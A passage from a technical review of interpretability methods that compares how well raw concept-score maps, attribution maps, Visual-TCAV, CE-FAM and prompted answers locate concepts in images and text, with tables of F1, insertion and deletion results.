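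Differences in method may explain why that last finding seems to conflict with the weak autoencoder results above. Tillman and Mossing's probe combines up to about 1,000 features, taking each one's maximum over the passage, whereas Goldberg and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use one feature per concept. Several features together may describe "harassment" much better than any one of them. Tillman and Mossing also cite two earlier comparisons that found little benefit from autoencoder features without taking the maximum over tokens.

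The studies' results differ more sharply for the last token. In the SuperActivator study, it scores 0.36 on COCO, lower than a random token. Tillman and Mossing used it as a standard choice for their probes, and found that averaging normalised embeddings over the passage was substantially worse. This is likely because the last token has a different role in images and prompts. In a photograph, it is the patch at the end of the sequence and doesn't need to summarise the rest. At the end of a prompt such as "Does the passage contain violence?", the answer comes next, so the model has to collect the relevant evidence there.

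The position of the question affects both the embeddings and the amount of computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so the passage's embeddings can reflect the question only if the question comes first. But then the model has to process the whole passage again for every concept. With 30 concepts, a 500-token passage and a 20-token question for each concept, it processes 15,600 tokens. If the question comes last, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result, which reduces the total to 1,100.

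Concept vectors need even less computation, because one pass through the model gives the scores for every concept. Checking all 4,503 photographs for all 83 Pascal concepts would take 4,503 passes with vectors and about 374,000 questions with prompting. For a single concept and a few inputs, this saving would hardly justify the work of collecting labels.

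## Localisation compared: attribution maps, raw concept scores and prompted answers

A detector can tell that a photograph contains a boat without showing where the boat is, so Goldberg and colleagues also tested localisation by comparing heatmaps with the regions and passages that people labelled. Attribution maps generally match the labels better when they explain alignment with the input's own SuperActivators instead of the concept vector. But on several datasets, no attribution map is as accurate as the map of raw concept scores, which takes only one forward pass.

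### The localisation test

Each of the nine attribution methods produces two maps per input. One explains alignment with the global target, the concept vector v_c. The other explains alignment with the local target, μ_c(x), which is the average embedding of the input's SuperActivators. Goldberg and colleagues ran the methods on CLIP and Llama for images and on Llama and Qwen for text, and built the concept vector in four ways (averages, linear separators and the two versions of k-means). With six main datasets, two models per dataset, four types of concept vector and nine methods, there are 6 × 2 × 4 × 9 = 432 comparisons between the targets.

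Every test input contains the concept and has at least one SuperActivator, so the detector has already detected the concept in all of them. Inputs with weak evidence for the concept are therefore probably underrepresented.

The study does not report how the cut-off for F1 was chosen, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose a cut-off marks 80% of the patches inside a concept and 20% of those outside. If the concept fills 40 of 256 patches, F1 is 0.56. If it fills only ten, F1 falls to 0.24, although the scores separate the two groups equally well.

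### Global and local targets

The local target matches or improves F1 in 96% of the 432 comparisons, and with linear separators it never lowers F1. For Llama's separators, LIME improves from 0.60 ± 0.01 to 0.68 ± 0.02 on OpenSurfaces, RISE from 0.33 ± 0.01 to 0.39 ± 0.02 on GoEmotions, and Grad-CAM from 0.39 ± 0.07 to 0.45 ± 0.08 on PERSUADE. The figures after ± are standard errors over repeated runs.

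These examples are among the larger gains. The average gain for Llama's separators on the six datasets is about 0.03, and six of the 54 comparisons are ties. DebugML's claim that "every single method improved" is therefore a little too strong for individual datasets. On COCO, for instance, Grad-CAM scores 0.37 and FullGrad 0.39 with either target.

Many of the gains are also smaller than their standard errors. On El Capitan, the gains are between 0.01 and 0.03, while the errors are around 0.10. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single gain, but the 54 comparisons are not independent because they share inputs and concept vectors.

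Scoring each token by its similarity to the local target μ_c(x) instead of v_c makes the raw score map less accurate. With Llama's separators, F1 falls on all eight datasets, for example from 0.65 to 0.50 on COCO and from 0.59 to 0.44 on Pascal. This makes sense because an average embedding includes the shared features that a separator leaves out. In the earlier two-entry example, open water has a cosine similarity of 0 with a separator along (0, 1), but about 0.55 with the average boat patch.

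It is less clear why the same target improves attribution maps. One possibility is that μ_c(x) lies closer to the directions of the embeddings in this image, so masking a boat patch changes the alignment more and the effect is easier to measure. The study does not test this conjecture.

Sparse autoencoder features produce less accurate maps than linear separators. With LIME, CLIP and the local target, they score 0.33 on COCO, 0.43 on OpenSurfaces and 0.45 on Pascal, while linear separators score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55. As in the detection tests, some of the difference may arise because the autoencoder features were available at only one depth.

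### Raw score maps against attribution maps

Goldberg and colleagues call the raw score map "direct alignment" and treat it as a baseline. The table compares it with the most accurate of the nine attribution maps on each dataset. All results use linear separators. The raw maps use the global target, and the attribution maps use the local one. The second model is CLIP for the four image datasets and Qwen for the four text datasets.

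| Dataset | Llama: raw map | Llama: best attribution map | Second model: raw map | Second model: best attribution map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.97 | 0.85 ± under 0.10 (LIME) | 0.76 | 0.68 ± 0.01 (LIME) |
| COCO | 0.65 | 0.55 ± 0.04 (SHAP) | 0.63 | 0.43 ± 0.00 (FullGrad) |
| GoEmotions | 0.52 | 0.39 ± 0.02 (RISE) | 0.48 | 0.42 ± 0.03 (RISE) |
| Pascal | 0.59 | 0.72 ± 0.01 (LIME, SHAP) | 0.67 | 0.55 ± 0.01 (LIME) |
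| OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.68 ± 0.02 (LIME) | 0.35 | 0.50 ± 0.03 (LIME) |
| PERSUADE | 0.35 | 0.45 ± 0.08 (Grad-CAM) | 0.27 | 0.24 ± 0.03 (SHAP-IQ) |
| El Capitan | 0.44 | 0.52 ± 0.10 (LIME and others) | 0.42 | 0.49 ± 0.11 (LIME and others) |
| iSarcasm | 0.83 | 0.92 ± 0.01 (RISE) | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.01 (RISE) |

The standard errors of the raw maps are all 0.01 or less. With Llama, the raw map does better on CLEVR, COCO and GoEmotions and worse on the other five datasets. Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results favours attribution, but using SHAP alone doesn't change which approach does better on any dataset.

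Some of the attribution wins are uncertain. Attribution's lead of 0.08 on El Capitan is smaller than the standard error, and its lead on PERSUADE is only slightly larger than the standard error. With the second model, the raw map wins on Pascal by 0.12, and attribution no longer leads on iSarcasm. OpenSurfaces is the only dataset where attribution clearly wins with both models. The raw map's three wins hold with both models, though its lead on GoEmotions is smaller with Qwen.

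Goldberg and colleagues report that attribution with the local target beats the raw map in most configurations. This holds if one takes the best attribution map in each case and counts all four kinds of concept vector. On the six main datasets, attribution then wins in 29 of 48 combinations, loses in 17 and ties in two. But with linear separators alone, attribution and the raw map each win six of the 12. The raw map is therefore the better one to try first for anyone with enough labels to train a separator, since it takes almost no extra computation once the model has processed the input.

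A map that marks only the SuperActivators would usually be a poor outline. If eight of the 40 boat patches are SuperActivators and no other patch is, precision is 1 but recall is only 0.20, so F1 is 0.33. Trusting only the tail is therefore better for detecting whether a boat is present than for finding its edges.

### Why the winner might vary

The quality of the concept vector probably explains part of the pattern. A linear separator learns from the same kind of token labels used to grade the map, so its raw score map is close to a simple segmentation model trained for the task. K-means vectors lack this advantage. When a k-means centre replaces the separator on CLEVR with Llama, the raw map's score falls from 0.97 to 0.52, while the score for LIME with the local target falls only from 0.85 to 0.78. On COCO, the raw map's score falls from 0.65 to 0.42, and LIME's rises slightly from 0.50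 to 0.52.

The same change has a different result with CLIP, whose k-means raw map still beats the best attribution map on COCO, by 0.47 to 0.38. Attribution maps therefore do not always outperform raw maps when the concept vector is weak.

Vector quality also does not explain the F1 of 0.31 on OpenSurfaces, where the separators learned from labelled patches too. The raw scores there overlap heavily, but the overlap alone may not be enough to produce an F1 that low. In the best layers, about 40% of the tokens within a material score above a cut-off that only 2% of out-of-concept tokens exceed. In a photograph with 40 patches of wood and 216 other patches, that cut-off would find 16 wood patches and wrongly mark about four others, giving an F1 of 0.53.

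The result may be lower because the study uses a less favourable cut-off or because attention raises the scores of patches next to the wood. The 2% figure would not reflect the second effect because the out-of-concept tokens come only from photographs without the material. Some materials also cover far fewer than 40 patches, which lowers F1 for any cut-off that makes mistakes. These explanations are conjecture, but one could test them by cutting every map with the same rule and adding a measure that needs no cut-off, such as AUROC over tokens.

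Some attribution methods may also do better than the raw map because they mask larger regions instead of single patches, which could help their maps cover a wooden table more evenly than a map of individual scores. But this cannot fully explain the OpenSurfaces results, since all nine methods beat the raw map there with Llama, including integrated gradients, which does not need to mask regions.

Coarse text labels do not explain the pattern either, since GoEmotions and iSarcasm have the same kind of labels but opposite results with Llama. The raw map beats attribution by 0.13 on GoEmotions and trails it by 0.09 on iSarcasm. In both datasets, the writer changes at the edge of each label, which may also inflate the scores.

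### Insertion and deletion with two targets

Goldberg and colleagues also report better faithfulness scores for the local target. On COCO with LIME and Llama's separators, insertion rises from 0.397 ± 0.008 to 0.438 ± 0.009, and deletion falls from 0.007 ± 0.001 to 0.005 ± 0.001. They tested LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and MFABA on all eight datasets, and insertion is higher with the local target in all 32 comparisons. Deletion is lower in 29 and tied in the other three, all with SHAP, so the paper's claim that deletion is always lower is slightly too strong.

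The scores for the global and local maps probably measure different things, so the local target's apparent advantage may not mean that its maps are more faithful. The study describes insertion and deletion as tests that "track how the target objective changes". This probably means that it scores the global map by alignment with v_c and the local map by alignment with μ_c(x), although it doesn't state this explicitly.

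Scoring each map on its own target can make one set of results look better even if the two maps are identical. Suppose that four patches contribute independently to each alignment:

| Patch | Contribution to alignment with v_c | Contribution to alignment with μ_c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Bow | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hull | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Water | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The attribution maps for both targets rank the patches in the same order, bow-hull-water-sky. The insertion score is 0.26 for v_c and 0.33 for μ_c(x), and the deletion score is 0.14 for v_c and 0.09 for μ_c(x). The local target, μ_c(x), looks better on both tests despite the identical ranking. The scores differ because the bow accounts for more of the alignment with μ_c(x) than with v_c.

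A target that depends on a few patches can improve both the insertion and deletion scores without improving the ranking. This could easily happen in the study, because μ_c(x) comes from a few patches of the same input. A difference in scale alone would not explain the results, since multiplying every value by 1.1 would raise the deletion score, where lower is better, as well as the insertion score.

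Scoring both maps on v_c, and then both on μ_c(x), would compare the targets on one scale. If the local map scored better on both, it would be the better ranking even of the tokens that drive alignment with the global vector. A further test could track the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the concept is present, since neither map uses that probability as its target.

Yuan and colleagues use a shared quantity of this kind to test VTRACE. For every attribution method, they track the geometric mean of the word probabilities in the same fixed response. For example, two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Using the same target makes their comparison between methods fair, unlike a comparison between v_c and μ_c(x) on separate targets.

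The very low deletion scores are also hard to interpret without knowing the alignment of the intact input. If that alignment were 0.4 and fell in a straight line, a deletion score of 0.005 would mean it reached zero after only 2.5% of the tokens were removed. This would be surprising for a large object, since the remaining patches should still show most of it. Perhaps the intact alignment is much lower than 0.4, blanking a few tokens disturbs all the embeddings, or negative values later in the curve cancel out positive ones. We would need to see the curves to decide between these explanations.

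### Accuracy and faithfulness for the same target

The scores do allow comparison between attribution methods that share a target. The table shows all nine methods with the local target and Llama's separators.

| Method | COCO: F1 | COCO: insertion | COCO: deletion | PERSUADE: F1 | PERSUADE: insertion | PERSUADE: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.439 | 0.005 | 0.43 | 0.122 | 0.017 |
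| LIME | 0.50 | 0.438 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.131 | 0.012 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.437 | 0.006 | 0.43 | 0.124 | 0.019 |
| CALM | 0.41 | 0.432 | 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.162 | 0.013 |
| RISE | 0.40 | 0.439 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.221 | 0.020 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.430 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.215 | 0.015 |
| MFABA | 0.39 | 0.443 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.013 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.38 | 0.433 | 0.006 | 0.39 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
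| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.434 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.167 | 0.011 |

On COCO, F1 ranges from 0.37 to 0.55, but insertion scores only range from 0.430 to 0.443. MFABA has the best insertion and deletion scores even though its F1 is one of the lowest. On PERSUADE, FullGrad has the second-best insertion score but the worst F1. SHAP ties for the second-best F1 despite having the worst insertion score.

The rank correlation between F1 and insertion is about 0.34 on COCO and −0.48 on PERSUADE. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only nine methods, but they don't support using agreement with human annotations as a substitute for a faithfulness test. Insertion and deletion also rank the methods differently on PERSUADE, where RISE has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score.

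The study does not report insertion or deletion scores for the raw score map. The map agrees with people better than attribution does on some datasets, but we do not know whether its highest-scoring tokens drive the model's alignment with the concept. With token mixing, blanking a high-scoring patch in the input might change very little. Both scores would be easy to compute, since a raw map ranks the tokens just as an attribution map does.

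### Maps for absent concepts

Because every test input contains the concept, the localisation scores do not penalise a method for marking a boat in a photograph without one. The earlier map marks 50 patches, 30 of them on the 40-patch boat, for an F1 of 0.67. If the same method also marks 50 patches in a boat-free photograph, recall across the two photographs stays at 0.75, but precision falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and F1 falls to 0.43.

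The local target partly protects against mapping absent concepts, because without SuperActivators the method cannot compute μ_c(x) or produce a map. In the photograph of the dog in the car mirror, the "person" scores are fairly high but none reaches the SuperActivator threshold, so the method would correctly produce no "person" map. Showing raw maps and global attribution maps only when the detector finds the concept would give them the same protection.

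This protection depends on the detector's accuracy. If a single misleading patch exceeds the threshold, its embedding becomes μ_c(x), and the map will show what drives alignment with that patch. This map could look as sharp as a correct one. A full test would run detection and localisation together on inputs with and without the concept, and count both missed concepts and maps produced for absent ones.

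### Visual-TCAV

Researchers have also built concept maps for convolutional networks. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start with a difference-in-means vector, average it over positions to get one weight pᵢ per channel, and compute

M = max(0, Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the activation map of channel i. At each position this is a dot product between the concept's weights and the local activations, so the result is a raw score map without its negative values.

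Their main addition is a scale that applies across images. Most heatmap displays stretch each map so that its highest value is as bright as possible, which can make an absent concept look present. De Santis and colleagues take a lower limit ℓ from example images without the concept and an upper limit u from examples with it. They then compute

M̂ = (M − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

after replacing values below ℓ with ℓ and values above u with u. With limits of 2 and 6, a boat patch that scores 5 gets 0.75. A photograph whose highest score is 1.8 gets 0 everywhere.

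The limits are based on the median, across the example maps, of each map's contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. For the values 0, 0, 1 and 3, the ordinary mean is 1 but the contraharmonic mean is 10/4 = 2.5, so it better represents the highly activated part of the map. This is still a rule of thumb, and an absent concept can exceed the lower limit if the image differs enough from the examples.

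Visual-TCAV separately estimates how much the concept matters for a class. It applies integrated gradients to the activation maps instead of the pixels and weights the attributions by how strongly each channel matches the concept. It then multiplies them by the concept map M̂ at each position and adds up the results. If three positions have M̂ values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and weighted attributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the concept's attribution is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4. Two concepts in the same place can therefore have similar maps but very different effects on the prediction.

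This separation is useful for cases like the boat classifier that relies on water. The map for "boat" could correctly cover the hull even though the concept "water" has a larger attribution to the class "boat" than the concept "boat" does. The attributions of different concepts are not shares of a whole, because concepts can overlap, as "car" and "wheel" do in an example from De Santis and colleagues.

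In a controlled experiment with a known correct explanation, they report closer agreement with that explanation than TCAV achieved. TCAV produces no maps, so this result concerns concept importance rather than localisation accuracy. Their experiments also use only convolutional networks, which do not mix distant positions through attention, so the concept maps may be less reliable in a transformer.

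### CE-FAM

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) measure how well concept maps match labelled regions in *CE-FAM*. They attach a small network to an image classifier and train it to predict CLIP's embedding of an image from the classifier's activations. The similarity between the predicted embedding and CLIP's embedding of a text such as "a photo of a boat" gives a concept score. Grad-CAM then shows which positions support the score. The method can handle any concept one can name, without labelled examples.

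They compared it with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two methods that link concepts to individual channels. The tests used ResNet-50 and Broden, the collection that includes Pascal and OpenSurfaces. In the table, EPG is the share of a map's total that falls inside the labelled region. NRA, which Kuroki and Yamasaki introduce, measures region accuracy. Higher values are better for both metrics.

| Type of concept | EPG: CLIP-Dissect | EPG: WWW | EPG: CE-FAM | NRA: CLIP-Dissect | NRA: WWW | NRA: CE-FAM |
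|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.197 | 0.179 | 0.233 | 0.327 | 0.322 | 0.459 |
| Parts | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.265 | 0.230 | 0.316 |
| Colours | 0.156 | 0.098 | 0.169 | 0.393 | 0.296 | 0.294 |
| Materials | 0.170 | 0.124 | 0.147 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.146 | 0.117 | 0.154 | 0.334 | 0.278 | 0.361 |

CE-FAM has the best average on both measures, mainly because of its lead on objects. CLIP-Dissect does better on colours by NRA and on materials by EPG. On the smaller ResNet-18, CE-FAM's average EPG is almost unchanged at 0.152, while CLIP-Dissect's falls to 0.114.

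All three methods place most of their maps' energy outside the labelled regions. Even for objects, CE-FAM's EPG is only 0.233. How poor this score is depends on the size of the regions, since a uniform map would have an EPG equal to the share of the image the object covers. The evaluation also takes the best NRA among the four highest-scoring candidate maps for each concept. A user without labels would not know which of the four to choose, so accuracy in practice could be lower.

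We cannot tell from these figures whether CE-FAM would beat the maps in the SuperActivator study, because EPG uses the sizes of the scores within a map, while F1 uses a cut-off, and the two evaluations use different models and sets of concepts. CE-FAM can run on a vision transformer by treating the embeddings as activation maps, so a direct comparison on Pascal and OpenSurfaces would be possible.

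CE-FAM's maps can also mislead as explanations of the classifier, because the added network learns to extract whatever helps it imitate CLIP, even if the classifier ignores that information. A map for "water" might show where the activations contain evidence of water without showing that the classifier uses it. Kuroki and Yamasaki address this with a separate contribution score. They replace the activations of the concept's most important channels with an average value, one channel at a time, and measure how much the class score falls. This is essentially a deletion test on channels, and it is better evidence of what the classifier uses than the map alone.

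### Prompted localisation

Goldberg and colleagues use prompting only for detection, so their results do not show how a prompted location would compare with a heatmap. Some vision-language models can answer "Where is the boat?" with the coordinates of a box or point, and a language model can quote the passage it identifies as sarcastic. One could grade these answers against the same labels, but their form would strongly affect the score.

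For example, suppose that the 40 boat patches form a triangular sail and hull, and that the smallest box around them covers 80 patches. Even a perfect box has a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. A point in the middle of the hull marks one patch, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/40 and an F1 of about 0.05. Checking only whether the point lands on the boat is fairer. One could also give the box or point to a segmentation model that draws an outline, but the score would then depend on both models.

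Quoted text has the opposite problem, because the text labels are coarse. In the post about college, quoting only "caffeine addiction" would find two of the 11 labelled words, giving a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.18 and an F1 of 0.31. A prompt can ask for the complete sarcastic remark, which would bring F1 to 1 if the model answered correctly. A heatmap cannot be instructed this way, so a comparison should either give both methods a way to learn the labelling convention or use labels that do not depend on it.

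Prompting also has an advantage when the concept is absent, since the output can be that there is no boat. The prompt should allow for this answer, because "Where is the boat?" implies that there is one, and the model may return a box anyway. For text, an automatic check can confirm that the quoted passage appears in the input, but not that it is sarcastic.

An accurate reply does not establish faithfulness. A vision-language model might recognise boats mainly by the water, as the Fisher-vector classifier does, and still return a good box around the hull if its training included boxes that people had drawn around boats. The box would show where the boat is, but not why the model said that the photograph contained one. A quotation has the same limitation, because the model writes it in response to a new request and may use a different computation from the one that produced the original answer.

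The removal tests for heatmaps can also test these replies. One would record the probability that the model answers "Yes" to "Is there a boat?", then ask again with the box it gives as the location blanked out, and again with random boxes of the same size blanked out instead. If the probability falls much more for the model's box than for the random ones, the answer depends on something inside that box. If it hardly changes, the model may rely on the surrounding water or infer the boat from the shape of the gap, so one should repeat the test, filling the blanked box in more than one way.

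An attribution method can also explain the reply itself. VTRACE can explain a selected part of a response, so one could target the box coordinates to see which patches influenced them. A second map, targeting the word "Yes", would show which patches influenced the model's decision that a boat was present. If the first map covers the hull and the second covers the water, the box is a good guide to the boat's position but a poor explanation of the model's answer.
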